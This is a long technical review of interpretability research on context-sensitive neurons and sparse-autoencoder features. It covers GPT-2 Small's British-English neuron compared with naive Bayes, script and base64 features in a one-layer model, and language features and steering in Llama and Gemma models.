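The German neuron in Pythia depends on attention heads that collect evidence from the preceding tokens, but recording the neuron's activations doesn't show how those heads combine the evidence. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) works this out for GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model. The analysis covers only the first layer, where the heads read the tokens directly. Unlike Pythia, GPT-2 runs each layer's MLP after its attention heads, so first-layer neurons can use what first-layer heads collect. One of them, neuron 704, activates on text in British and other Commonwealth English. Its input from these heads is simple enough to write down and compare term by term with Bayes' rule.

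### Positional kernels

An attention head computes a score for each token so far, exponentiates the scores, and divides by their total to get its weights. In GPT-2 each score depends on both the token and its position. Gibson found an approximation that separates the two:

weight on token i = position factor of i × content factor of i ÷ total of these products over all tokens

The position factors, scaled to sum to one, form the head's positional kernel, the set of weights the head would use if every token in the text were identical. The approximation typically moves only about 5% of a head's attention to different positions.

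The kernels in the first layer come in three shapes. Some fall mostly on the last few tokens, which helps with recognising short phrases. Others are nearly uniform across the text. Six heads have kernels that decay slowly, over about 50 tokens according to *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT 2*, an earlier post by Gibson. These heads supply neuron 704 with its summary of the surrounding text.

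The total in the formula is awkward because it depends on every token. If it varied freely, the effect of "colour" on a neuron would depend on all the words around it. For a broad head, though, the total is an average over many tokens, and such averages tend to be stable. If the tokens were independent draws from one distribution, then

variance of the total = sum of squared kernel weights × variance of the content factor

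When a head spreads its attention evenly over m tokens, the squares of its attention weights sum to 1/m. If the content factors have a standard deviation of half their mean, the total varies by about 22% for a head that covers 5 tokens and by 5% for one that covers 100.

Tokens in real text are not independent, so Gibson also measured the totals, using "the" as the current token. The totals were fairly steady within each text and mostly similar across 1,000 texts from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. The exceptions were mainly heads whose attention depends on whether a token is a stop word (a very common word such as "the" or "of"). Code has an unusual share of stop words, so its totals were unusual in two of the six heads.

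### A fixed contribution from each token

Since the totals change so little, Gibson replaces them with constants, measured on a single "calibration text" with an average share of stop words. The six kernels are also similar enough to replace with one. What remains is a sum:

input to the neuron ≈ sum over tokens of kernel weight × contribution of the token

Gibson calls this approximation the contextual circuit. It makes the contribution of "colour" to neuron 704 a fixed number, calculated from the model's weights, which the kernel only scales by distance. In the example below, the kernel weight is 0.02 at the current position and falls by 2% with each step back, which is one way to decay over about 50 tokens. The contributions are invented, and all other tokens contribute nothing.

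| Token | Steps back | Kernel weight | Contribution | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "colour" | 5 | 0.018 | +6 | +0.108 |
| "Labour" | 20 | 0.013 | +5 | +0.067 |
| "Center" | 60 | 0.006 | −6 | −0.036 |

The neuron receives an input of about 0.14, which favours British English. The grammar of the passage makes no difference, and a "colour" inside a quotation has the same effect as any other at the same distance.

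Gibson calculated how much every vocabulary token contributes to each first-layer neuron and kept the neurons with at least 20 strong contributions, a threshold chosen to select at least 100 neurons. For neuron 704, the 50 tokens with the most positive contributions include "colour", "Labour", "whilst" and "organisation", and the 50 with the most negative include "color", "Center", "gotten" and "mom". Fragments such as "emphas" and "summar" also contribute positively, probably because GPT-2 has single tokens for many American spellings but splits British ones like "summarise".

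Many of the cues are unrelated to spelling. "London", "BBC", "NHS" and the pound sign raise the neuron's activation, while "Texas", "GOP" and "baseball" lower it. An American newspaper's report on the London stock market could therefore raise the activation without containing any British spellings. This is not necessarily a fault, because if the neuron estimates where a text was written, the text's subject is also evidence, though weaker than spelling.

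The same method found neurons for astronomy (508), religious texts (1710) and code (1498), and others for registers such as legal and informal language. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* also found long-range context features in several model families, using learned dictionaries instead of a calculation from the weights.

Unlike the sparse probes used on Pythia, Gibson's method needs no labels, and it covers the whole vocabulary, including rare tokens. Neuron 704 wasn't even active on the calibration text. But Gibson had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, name the neurons from their lists of tokens, so many of the names only describe what the words have in common. The method is also hard to apply to Pythia, whose attention encodes position by rotating vectors. A Pythia attention head might attend more to one token than another at some distances but not at others,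 so its content factors may vary with distance.

### How well the approximation fits

To test the contextual circuit, Gibson put "the" at the current position, ran the real model, and measured what the six heads contributed to each neuron's input. Over 1,000 random texts from OpenWebText, the median correlation between the approximation and the measured contribution was 0.9485 across the neurons, and the median fraction of variance unexplained was 0.1426.

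A correlation of 0.9485 would leave only about 10% of the variance unexplained if the approximation had the right scale and offset, so some of the error is probably systematic. This comparison is rough because the two medians may come from different neurons. Gibson noticed a small bias in some neurons but had no explanation for it. The cause is clearer for the religion neuron, whose input the approximation consistently underestimated on the Bible, which has an unusual share of stop words. The approximation worked well for the astronomy neuron, where both test texts had an ordinary share.

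These figures describe the input from six heads, but the neuron's activation also depends on the current token and the other heads. In the earlier post, Gibson included approximations of those contributions for the religion neuron. He usually predicted correctly whether the neuron would fire, but his predictions were off by about 0.5 in either direction at individual positions.

Neuron 704's effect on the forecast is less clear. Neuron 300 responds to the same British tokens but pushes the output in the opposite direction, and Gibson suggests that the two may cancel to keep their total output from getting too large. If one neuron turns on at a higher level of evidence than the other, their combined output would rise at first and then level off, roughly as a probability does when log-odds increase. Gibson doesn't compare their thresholds, so this is only a possibility.

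### The comparison with naive Bayes

Naive Bayes is a simple method for classifying documents by their words. It uses the log-odds form of Bayes' rule, but naively treats the words as independent once the class is known:

log-odds of British = log prior odds + sum over words of log [ p(word | British) ÷ p(word | American) ]

Neuron 704 has a form similar to naive Bayes. Each token contributes a fixed positive or negative amount, and the neuron's threshold could act as the prior. Gibson makes this comparison in the post, with two reservations. Naive Bayes normally gives a word the same weight wherever it appears, whereas the kernel gives distant tokens less weight. GPT-2 Small also represents its 50,257 tokens with vectors of only 768 numbers, so training can't set each token's contribution independently. In the later paper, the instructions to DeepSeek-R1 describe the neurons as performing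 naive Bayes classification.

Gibson didn't test this interpretation. For it to hold, each token's contribution would have to be proportional to its log-likelihood ratio. "Colour" should count for much more than "London", for example, because American writers often mention London but rarely write "colour". Gibson publishes the words but not the sizes of their contributions. Researchers could check this by estimating each token's ratio from labelled British and American text and plotting it against the token's contribution.

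They could check the threshold as well. Nielsen, Kirov and Roark (2023), in *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models*, counted pairs of words with distinct British and American spellings in the same passage of OpenWebText. Both words were American in 79.7% of pairs, both were British in 11.5%, and there was one of each in 8.8%. British spellings therefore made up about 16% of the words in these pairs, which gives prior log-odds of about −1.67. This figure is rough because it comes from pairs of words, not documents. Still, a neuron that worked like naive Bayes should start with an offset against British of about this size, measured in the units of its contributions.

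### Why an average is not a sum

Even if every contribution were exactly right, an attention head would combine them in the wrong way, because it averages them instead of adding them as naive Bayes does. If the tokens in a British text contribute 0.2 each on average, the sum grows from 2 after 10 tokens to 20 after 100, while the average stays at 0.2.

With the prior of −1.67, the sum gives log-odds of 0.33 after 10 tokens, or a probability of 0.58 that the text is British. After 100 tokens the probability is almost 1. The average gives a probability of 0.19 at both lengths. As more tokens are read, the prior has less influence on the sum, but its influence on the average stays the same.

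Multiplying the average by a constant doesn't solve the problem. A factor of 50 would turn 0.2 into 10, which is correct after 50 tokens but far too high after 10 and too low after 100.

*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves a general version of this limit. If attention has no information about position or order, it keeps only the proportions of the tokens, so the sequences "10" and "1100" get the same representation. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) gives a practical example, in which a standard transformer layer scored below 33% at counting the cells of each colour in a grid. The paper attributes this to the attention weights summing to one, because the later part of the layer then lacked the total number of cells it needed to convert proportions into counts.

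Gibson's study doesn't show whether neuron 704 reaches this limit. It lists contributions for a single position, halfway through the model's 1,024-token window, with "the" as the current token. Gibson also compared the approximation with the true input at every position in some texts, again with "the" as the current token, but this was to check the approximation. Testing whether the neuron's input grows with length would require keeping the density of British cues constant and measuring the input as the text gets longer.

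### Restoring the count from position

GPT-2 has information about position because it adds a position vector to each token's vector. Multiplying the average by the number of tokens recovers the sum. A single neuron can't multiply its inputs, but a group of neurons could approximate the product.

A single neuron could still classify texts correctly. In the example, British is more probable when the average multiplied by the number of tokens exceeds 1.67, so the average must exceed 0.167 after 10 tokens but only 0.017 after 100. A neuron whose threshold fell with position in this way would fire on the right texts at both lengths, though its output wouldn't equal the log-odds.

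A model can also recover length from its attention to the start of the text. In *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024), attention on a start token served as a proxy for a count, because its share shrinks as more tokens compete with it. Something similar happens in GPT-2 Small, where Gibson reports that a marker at the start of the text takes a disproportionate share of attention for the first 50 to 100 tokens. If the marker contributes nothing and takes half the attention, an average of 0.2 becomes 0.1. If it takes a tenth, the average becomes 0.18. The signal therefore grows with length at first, even when the evidence is steady.

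*Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single layer of ordinary attention can't output an exact count with finite parameters. Such a layer can get close enough for rounding to give the right number, but only if some of its parameters grow with the maximum length. Estimating the variety of English takes much less precision, since log-odds of 10 and 20 lead to nearly the same forecast. The signal mainly needs to grow while the variety is still uncertain, which can be hundreds of tokens when the cues are weak.

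### When forgetting is correct

A full sum is the right way to combine evidence only if the hidden cause stays the same. If a text can switch between British and American English, older cues are weaker evidence of the current variety and should count for less, so the kernel's decay might be correct. The table compares a full sum with a fading sum, which discounts each contribution by 2% per step back, and with the kernel's average multiplied by 50. Each token again contributes 0.2, and all three leave out the prior.

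| Tokens read | Full sum | Fading sum | Kernel average × 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 100 | 20 | 8.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 10 |

The average matches the fading sum late in the text but is far too high at the start. The start marker shifts the signal in the right direction by weakening it where the average is too high. The six heads and the marker together could therefore approximate a fading sum, which is probably the strongest argument for interpreting neuron 704 as an estimate. Nobody appears to have measured whether the marker's share falls at the right rate.

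GPT-2's training text probably doesn't justify so much forgetting. For two equally common varieties, a 2% discount per token is about right near even odds if the text has a 1% chance of switching varieties at each token, or one switch every 100 tokens on average. Few documents change their spelling that often. In OpenWebText, Nielsen and colleagues found that a British spelling followed another British spelling 66% of the time when the words were adjacent and 72% when they were further apart, so consistency didn't fall with distance.

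GPT-2's spelling became less consistent as the cue got further away. Nielsen and colleagues gave the model the start of a list containing one British or American spelling, then compared the probabilities of the two spellings of another word. The British spelling had a probability of 0.64 directly after a British cue and 0.51 with ten neutral words in between. With an American cue, it was 0.13 directly after the cue and 0.17 with the ten words in between. In log-odds, the difference between a British and an American cue shrank by roughly a third, from about 2.5 to 1.6. A discount of 2% per token would produce almost the same drop over the 20 or so tokens that ten words and their commas take up. That may be a coincidence, because the 2% is a rough figure and eleven more layers act on the spelling after the first.

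The same study came close to testing the prior, though in a different model, Google's T5. Nielsen and colleagues trained T5 further on equal numbers of British and American sentences, each consistent in its spelling. If this had changed only the model's prior, the log-odds of a British spelling should have risen by about 1.4 after either cue, given the share of British spellings in T5's original training text. After an American cue, the probability of a British spelling rose from 0.14 to 0.34, an increase of 1.15 in log-odds. After a British cue, it fell slightly, from 0.61 to 0.56. The extra training made T5 less biased towards American spelling, but it also weakened the model's response to the cues, even though every cue in the new text was reliable.

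## Dictionary features for scripts and encodings in a one-layer model

Gibson based his comparison with naive Bayes on the form of neuron 704's input and didn't check the sizes of its contributions against likelihood ratios. In an earlier study, *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) did compare activations with estimated likelihood ratios, for properties that are easier to define than the variety of English. They trained sparse autoencoders on a very small transformer and examined its features for Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a code that writes any data in 64 ordinary characters. They chose these four because simple rules can identify such text, so the features aren't a typical sample.

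### The model and its dictionaries

The transformer has a single layer, in which attention heads feed 512 MLP neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, then trained SAEs on the neurons' activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. The four features come from the dictionary with 4,096 entries. When that dictionary's reconstructions replaced the real activations, the model kept 79% of the reduction in loss that the neurons provide.

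Only one neuron had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and just one of those examples was Arabic. The neuron that best matched the Arabic feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Bricken and colleagues suggest that this is efficient, because a text is rarely in two languages at once, so one neuron can serve several. Gurnee and colleagues had argued for dedicated neurons in Pythia. Both arguments may be right, since a language rarely appears with other languages but can appear with other features, and a model with 512 neurons has few to dedicate to single languages.

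### How the authors measured the evidence

For each context, the authors estimated how much more probable a stretch of text is in that context than in the training data as a whole:

log ratio = log [ p(text | context) ÷ p(text) ]

They estimated p(text) by multiplying the overall frequencies of the tokens, as if the tokens were independent. For DNA, they gave each of the letters A, T, C and G a probability of 1/4. The token "AGT" therefore has a probability of 1/64 in DNA. If it made up one in 100,000 tokens overall (an invented figure), it would add 7.4 to the log ratio. For base64, they gave each of the 64 characters a probability of 1/64 and any other character a probability of 10⁻¹⁰.

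The text before a DNA sequence may be ordinary English, so the authors computed the ratio for different stretches ending at the current token and kept the highest. A long run of DNA builds up a high log ratio, but a space rules out any stretch that contains it. They also required at least two tokens for DNA, because a single token like "CAT" also occurs in other text.

For Arabic and Hebrew, they used Bayes' rule to rewrite the ratio as p(context | text) ÷ p(context). They set p(Arabic | text) to 1 if every character was in the Arabic Unicode blocks, and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. For tokens that hold only part of a character, they used the fraction of the token's occurrences that were in Arabic. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens, so the log ratio is about 6.6 for text of any length entirely in Arabic script.

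The Arabic and Hebrew ratios are nearly yes-or-no labels, so they can't test whether a feature accumulates evidence. The DNA ratio could have tested this, but its values fell into two clusters and the authors reduced it to positive or negative. The ratios also leave out the prior, and adding a constant for it wouldn't change a correlation. A high correlation therefore mainly shows that a feature is active in the right places.

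### High and low activations

The Arabic feature was active on tokens that were 81% Arabic script. The share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where its activation exceeded 5. Even the weakest activations were strong evidence of Arabic, since they raised its probability from 0.13% to 25%, an increase of 5.5 in log-odds. Activations above 5 raised the log-odds by another 5.0.

Activation therefore rises with the probability of Arabic, as it would if the feature estimated that probability, but a detector that responded more strongly to more distinctive characters would produce the same pattern. Bricken and colleagues offer three explanations for the non-Arabic tokens at the low end. The log ratio may be wrong, because it counts spaces, line breaks and punctuation inside Arabic text as non-Arabic. The model may be uncertain but calibrated, with activation proportional to its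 confidence. Or the dictionary may be too small, so that features it lacks appear as weak activations of the ones it has.

A second transformer, trained on the same data from a different random initialization, gives some evidence against the calibration explanation. Its dictionary contained a very similar Arabic feature that was more specific at activations between 0 and 1. Two equally good models should be about equally unsure on the same text, so at least some of the weak activations probably come from quirks of the particular model or dictionary.

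| Feature | Correlation with the log ratio | Correlation with the closest feature in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

All four features agree better with their counterparts in the other model than with the log ratio, so much of the mismatch between the features and the ratio probably comes from the ratio. The DNA feature, for example, stayed on in "TGG AGT", where the space rules out DNA under the log-ratio formula. It also fired on the punctuation in "5'-TCT" before any DNA letters appeared, because that prefix usually introduces a sequence. A detector for runs of the four letters would have missed both. At the start of a sequence, the feature sometimes stayed off for the first few tokens. This could mean that it accumulates evidence, but a switch that turns on after two or three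 DNA tokens would behave the same way.

The low correlation for base64 may be the most interesting result. Hexadecimal strings, which use only the digits and the letters A to F, have a high base64 ratio because every character is valid base64. But if each code uses all its characters equally often, each character in such a string is four times as probable under hexadecimal, and ten characters favour hexadecimal by about a million to one. A good estimate of the probability that text is base64 should therefore fall on such a string. Bricken and colleagues report that a separate feature predicts hexadecimal, and they attribute the low correlation mostly to text of this kind, as we would expect if evidence for hexadecimal lowered the base64 feature's activation. However, the feature could also simply respond to characters that hexadecimal lacks, and they don't track its activation along a string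 as the evidence for hexadecimal builds up.

### The effect on the next token

A one-layer model has no later layers that could use a feature, so the feature can only affect the model's prediction of the next token. For each possible next token, the feature adds its activation times a fixed weight to the score that the model converts into a probability. (This is approximate, because the model also rescales its internal vector.) The authors chose a logarithmic measure of evidence because they expected such features to track log-likelihoods.

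The mixture formula supports this choice. Suppose Arabic and English share no tokens. The probability of an Arabic token is then the probability that the text is Arabic times the token's probability in Arabic, and likewise for English. Dividing one by the other gives

p(Arabic token) ÷ p(English token) = odds of Arabic × ratio of the two forecasts

Token scores are on a log scale, so a feature equal to the log-odds of Arabic could give exactly the right forecast by adding its value to the score of every Arabic token. Scripts come close to this ideal case.

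The method fails for tokens that both kinds of text share. Suppose a full stop has a probability of 0.05 in either language and the text is 5% likely to be Arabic. If the feature adds 5 to the scores of the Arabic-only tokens, all other tokens become less likely, and the full stop's probability drops to 0.006 when it should stay at 0.05. In Bricken and colleagues' examples, ablating the Arabic feature made Arabic tokens less likely and a full stop more likely. The only tokens the feature suppressed were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. This fits the additive mechanism but not the mixture formula, although other features could correct the error in ordinary text.

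Base64 shares many more tokens with other text than Arabic script does. For example, "fr" is both valid base64 and an abbreviation for French. The base64 feature's weights on such tokens varied gradually, whereas the Arabic feature's weights split clearly into Arabic tokens and the rest.

The authors also fixed the Arabic feature at its highest observed value and gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10. The model then wrote Arabic script instead of continuing the count. Such tests matter because a dictionary can pick up patterns in text that the model doesn't use. When the authors shuffled the transformer's weights and trained a new SAE, some of the SAE's features still responded to parts of recognisable contexts such as code. The size of the effect of fixing the Arabic feature in the original model has not been tested against the mixture formula.

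### One base64 feature becomes three

The smallest dictionary, with 512 entries, had one base64 feature, which seemed to activate on every token of a base64 string. The 4,096-entry dictionary had three base64 features, and the 16,384-entry dictionary had many more. The authors call this feature splitting.

Of the three features, one responds more to letters and another to digits. They predict nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit feature gives much less weight to digits. This is because two adjacent digits usually form one token in the model's vocabulary, such as "89", so a single-digit token suggests that the next character isn't a digit.

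The third feature, which took longer to identify, responds strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. When decoded, its strongest examples contain stretches of readable text, unlike those of the other two features. The third feature therefore seems to distinguish encoded text from other encoded data, such as images.

Only this third feature and the original one are good candidates for hidden causes. Whether someone encoded text or an image affects the whole string and may reflect what kind of file it came from. The letter and digit features combine a lasting fact, that the string is base64, with a fact about the current token. Even if the model's estimate for base64 stays near 100% throughout, the letter feature drops to zero on a digit and returns on the next letters. Recovering that estimate from the larger dictionary therefore requires combining all three features. The third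 feature may also be a detector for common fragments like "ICAgICAg", because the authors identified it from its strongest examples.

The Arabic feature has similar gaps. In several examples it stayed off on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", while another Arabic feature fired. Later work calls it absorption when a specific feature replaces a general one like this. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that absorption lowers the training penalty. Suppose an activation vector is the sum of an "Arabic" direction and an "al-" direction, which are at right angles and each have a strength of 1. Two separate features would add 2 to the penalty, while a single feature pointing between the two directions can reconstruct the same vector with an activation, and so a penalty, of 1.41. The SAE therefore lowers the penalty by 0.59 if it turns the Arabic feature off, even though the text is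 certainly Arabic.

The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that average absorption rates in a broad set of dictionaries reached about 0.35 and increased with dictionary size and sparsity. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) treats absorption as a form of splitting, in which the general feature comes to mean "none of the specific cases". A larger dictionary is therefore not necessarily better for finding an estimate of a document's language.

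### A hundred features for "the"

Splitting also produces features that respond to a common word in one kind of text. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context. In the smallest dictionary, a feature for "the" in mathematical prose raises the probability of general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". Larger dictionaries split this feature by field. Their feature for "the" in machine learning text raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", and the one for abstract algebra raises the probability of "quotient" and "subgroup".

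The SAE may have created some of these pairs, because one combined entry is sparser than two even if the model stores "the" and "mathematics" separately. But Bricken and colleagues think the model probably does use combined features to some extent, because they allow sharper predictions. A combined feature can boost the particular nouns that follow "the" in mathematical text, whereas separate features could only add a boost for words that follow "the" to a boost for mathematical words.

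In the mixture formula, the forecast for each kind of document also depends on the latest words, so a feature for "the" in mathematics resembles the forecast for mathematical text after the word "the". Its activation could encode the probability that the text is mathematical, but only at that word. To check this, researchers could compare its activations at successive uses of "the" as a mathematical passage gets longer. An average over all tokens would be close to zero however high the probability was, because the feature is inactive at most tokens.

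### What the SAE does to weak evidence

For the Arabic feature, setting negative values to zero discards most of the range where the model would be uncertain. Among tokens that barely activated the feature, 25% were already Arabic, so if activation follows the probability of Arabic, every probability from the prior of 0.13% up to roughly 25% appears as zero. The activation therefore can't show where an estimate starts or how it responds to the first weak cues. Researchers could use the weighted sum before negative values are set to zero, but training doesn't directly push the SAE to make those values meaningful.

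The sparsity penalty also makes the remaining values too small. If a feature's true strength is a and the penalty is λ per unit of activation, the SAE minimises

(a − f)² + λf

which gives f = a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 1, a strength of 6 becomes 5.5, one of 0.6 becomes 0.1, and one of 0.4 disappears. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, who introduced a modified design called the gated SAE in 2024, describe this shrinkage as a systematic bias. Their design separates the decision about which features are active from the estimate of how strong they are. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* traces part of the error in SAE reconstructions to the same cause.

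A constant shrinkage would be easy to correct, but absorption is harder because it varies from token to token. In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a general feature sometimes fired weakly because a specific one had taken over part of its role. A feature can therefore activate weakly even when the evidence for what it represents is overwhelming.

Activations also have no upper limit, whereas a probability stops at 1. They could represent log-odds, which have no limit either, but researchers would still have to find the scale and offset for each feature. Nothing makes the converted values consistent, so the Arabic and Hebrew features could both indicate a probability of 90% on the same token. The SAE was also trained on shuffled activations from many documents, so its training did not encourage features to stay steady from one token to the next, unlike the training of later dictionaries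 that model time.

### The same features in larger models

"Towards Monosemanticity", which studied the one-layer model, presented scaling the method to large models as one of the most important open problems. Templeton and colleagues later showed that SAEs also find interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, many of which respond to the same concept in several languages. Features for scripts also appear in other models. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of dictionary features, lists one for Arabic script in a dictionary of about 131,000 entries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and another in a dictionary twice that size for Google's Gemma 3 27B.

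Language models wrote these labels from examples of each feature's activations, which is a much weaker check than the comparison with a log ratio. For one GPT-2 Small feature on Neuronpedia, one model wrote "Hebrew text" and another described characters from non-Latin scripts, particularly Arabic letters.

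## Natural-language and programming-language features in larger models

A feature for Arabic script can rely on the characters alone, but a feature that separates Italian from Portuguese needs finer cues or more context, because the two languages share an alphabet and many words. Studies from 2025 and 2026 looked for such features mainly in open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, most of them from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families. They also raise the problem that the language a model is reading may differ from the language it is about to write, which is not apparent in ordinary text.

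### How researchers select language features

One method ranks dictionary features by their average activation on text in the target language minus their average on text in other languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies that use this method, one led by Deng and the other by Chou. Gurnee and colleagues had earlier scored neurons in Pythia in the same way.

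Andrylie and colleagues look instead at how often a feature is active. Their method, SAE-LAPE, adapts an earlier one for neurons. Let p be the share of tokens in a language on which the feature is active, and let q be that share divided by the sum of the shares for all languages. Then

entropy = − sum over languages of q × ln q

Low entropy means the feature's activity is concentrated in few languages. With 15 languages, a feature equally active in all of them has an entropy of 2.71. A feature active on 60% of Italian tokens and 1% of tokens in every other language has an entropy of 0.98.

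A feature for a single rare Italian word would also have very low entropy. SAE-LAPE therefore keeps a feature only if, in at least one language, it is active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples. It also drops the feature if its activation rate in any other language reaches half of its highest rate. But a feature can meet the 10% requirement by firing only on Italian articles and common endings. Many of the selected features in early layers seem to respond to suffixes, word stems and function words, according to descriptions that a language model wrote from examples.

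Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, need text only in the target language. They take 100 sentences and pair each with a sequence of random tokens of similar length. They then apply this rule:

language features = features active in at least a share τ of the sentences, minus features active in at least a share τ of the random sequences

With τ = 1, a feature must be active somewhere in every sentence. Wong and colleagues use the random sequences to identify features for punctuation, spacing and other general patterns, which make up nearly all of the initial list. When they did not filter out these features, steering accuracy fell by a factor of about 18.

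The filter may also remove some crude word detectors. A random sequence drawn from the vocabulary of a mainly English model will almost always contain something that looks like an English word, so a feature that fires on any such word would be active in nearly every one. This could be one reason LangFIR finds so few features for English. Wong and colleagues instead attribute the small number to English being entangled with general concepts in these models.

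### How many features a language has

In Llama 3.1 8B, LangFIR typically found fewer than five features per language in the layer it examined. SAE-LAPE found 540 features for 15 languages among about two million in the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. That is an average of 36 per language, or two to three per layer, so the two methods roughly agree on the number per layer.

The number of language-specific features also depends on the SAEs. Those for Llama 3.2 1B were trained on text that was 74% English, with the rest in German, French, Spanish and Italian. These five languages had fewer language-specific features than the other ten. Andrylie and colleagues suggest that English features may be more finely divided, and so less likely to be active in nearly every example.

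Wong and colleagues compared the strongest feature for each of five languages: English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese. None was strongly active outside its own language, and the English feature was weak even on English text. The comparison included no close relative of Portuguese, so it doesn't show whether the Portuguese feature would stay inactive on Spanish text. It also used averages over single sentences, which hide any build-up of evidence.

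SAE-LAPE found most language features in the middle and late layers. LangFIR found the most in the earliest and latest layers, but the late ones were much more active. In the SAE-LAPE work, Andrylie and colleagues also calculated which tokens each feature's direction would promote if it acted directly on the output. Early features tended to promote English or a mixture of languages, and later ones increasingly promoted words in the language they respond to.

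### Reading one language and writing another

In a French novel, the next word is in the same language as the text so far. But when an English prompt asks for a German translation, the next word should be German, even though everything the model has read may be English. The mixture formula uses the probability of each language for the next word. In the translation case, a feature that correctly represents the prompt's language would give the wrong forecast if the model used it to estimate that probability.

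Texts in a single language can't separate these two variables, because they agree at almost every token. All the selection methods above could therefore find a feature that tracks either one. A feature's position in the network gives some indication of which it tracks, since much of the processing between input and output appears to be shared across languages.

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, studied features shared across languages in Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages. They trained probes for concepts such as gender, number and tense in each language, using activations from a middle layer, and identified the 32 dictionary features with the most influence on each probe. Up to half of these features were the same across languages, and one was among the most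 influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. In Llama, ablating all the features shared by at least two languages lowered the probes' performance to 61% on average. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop.

Other studies find shared processing too. Zhang, Yu and colleagues report evidence of shared circuits for grammatical tasks in English and Chinese. Willison (2025) summarises a finding from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and found the same kind of shared structure, even in models trained without English.

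If the middle of the network represents meaning and grammar in a form largely shared across languages, another signal must determine the output language. Harrasse and colleagues found that this signal comes partly from a small set of frequently active features near the end of the network, and that intervening on them changes the output language. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* (2026) similarly identifies small groups of neurons that help a model track the intended language, and describes a separate process that represents meaning.

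Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on their grammar probes had no similar effect on generated text. Likewise, language features that reflect what a model has read may not control what it writes. To distinguish features for the language being read from features for the language about to be written, researchers could record both at the end of an English prompt that requests German, just before the first German word. The first kind should still indicate English, while the second should already indicate German.

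### Suppressing and raising the features

Andrylie and colleagues changed all of a language's features together, at every token and across all layers of Llama 3.2 1B. They added or subtracted a fixed fraction of each feature's highest observed activation, so subtracting could make an activation negative. The table gives the results for the Italian features at one strength.

| Language of the text | Original perplexity | Change with Italian features suppressed | Change with Italian features raised |
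|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 20.6 | +65.2 | −0.5 |
| French | 18.4 | +0.5 | +201.8 |
| Spanish | 25.2 | +0.6 | +113.8 |
| Portuguese | 28.3 | +1.4 | +94.2 |
| German | 24.0 | +0.6 | +4.2 |
| English | 40.1 | +1.1 | +0.7 |

This is roughly what one would expect if the features represented the log-odds that the text is Italian. The probability of Italian is already close to one in Italian text and close to zero in other text, so raising it further in the first case or lowering it in the second changes little. But a simple on-off switch would level off in the same way.

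The damage to French, Spanish and Portuguese is more informative. Suppose the log-odds of Italian are −4 in a French text and −12 in an English one (invented figures). Adding 6 would raise the probability of Italian to 0.88 in the French text but only to 0.002 in the English one, so a model with graded estimates would confuse related languages first. But the Italian features may also just raise the probability of short words and endings that compete with French ones, without any estimate of the language. If the model accumulates evidence, the same addition should do less damage later in a French passage, where the evidence against Italian is stronger, but the published averages don't show whether it does.

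Suppression at the same strength raised perplexity by 1.0 on Russian, 2.1 on German, and 2.5 on French, but by 484 on Portuguese and about 1,000 on Turkish. The number of features doesn't explain this variation, since Russian had 26 features and German had 13. Redundancy may explain some of the small effects, as with single neurons.

Wong and colleagues used a different kind of ablation on Llama 3.1 8B, removing everything along the directions of a language's two strongest features, one layer at a time. The loss rose substantially on the target language and hardly at all on others, with larger effects in later layers. English was again an exception, with almost no change in loss.

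The effects were less language-specific in a test of what pronouns refer to. When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed the Portuguese features in every layer, accuracy on the English version fell from 81% to 51%, close to chance. Suppressing them only in layers 3 to 13 left accuracy at 79%. The drop may come from disrupting the earliest or latest layers, but it shows that a small effect on perplexity in other languages doesn't guarantee that the model still works normally in them.

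### How reliably steering changes the language

To test steering, Wong and colleagues gave models an English sentence to translate without naming the target language. They averaged the selected features' activations over text in the target language, combined the features' directions in proportion to those averages, and added the result at the last token at each generation step. A separate language classifier, fastText, checked the output. The table gives the success rate over 12 languages and three datasets. The difference of means is the usual steering method described earlier.

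| Model | LangFIR | Difference of means | Language named in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 62.2% | 53.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.2% | 85.3% | 94.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.3% | 74.2% | 95.2% |

The paper reports 67.7% for LangFIR on Llama, but that average leaves out cases where no output was in the target language. Including them lowers the average to the 61.3% in the table and LangFIR's combined score for accuracy and translation quality from 23.4 to 21.7, which puts it behind three other steering methods instead of ahead of them.

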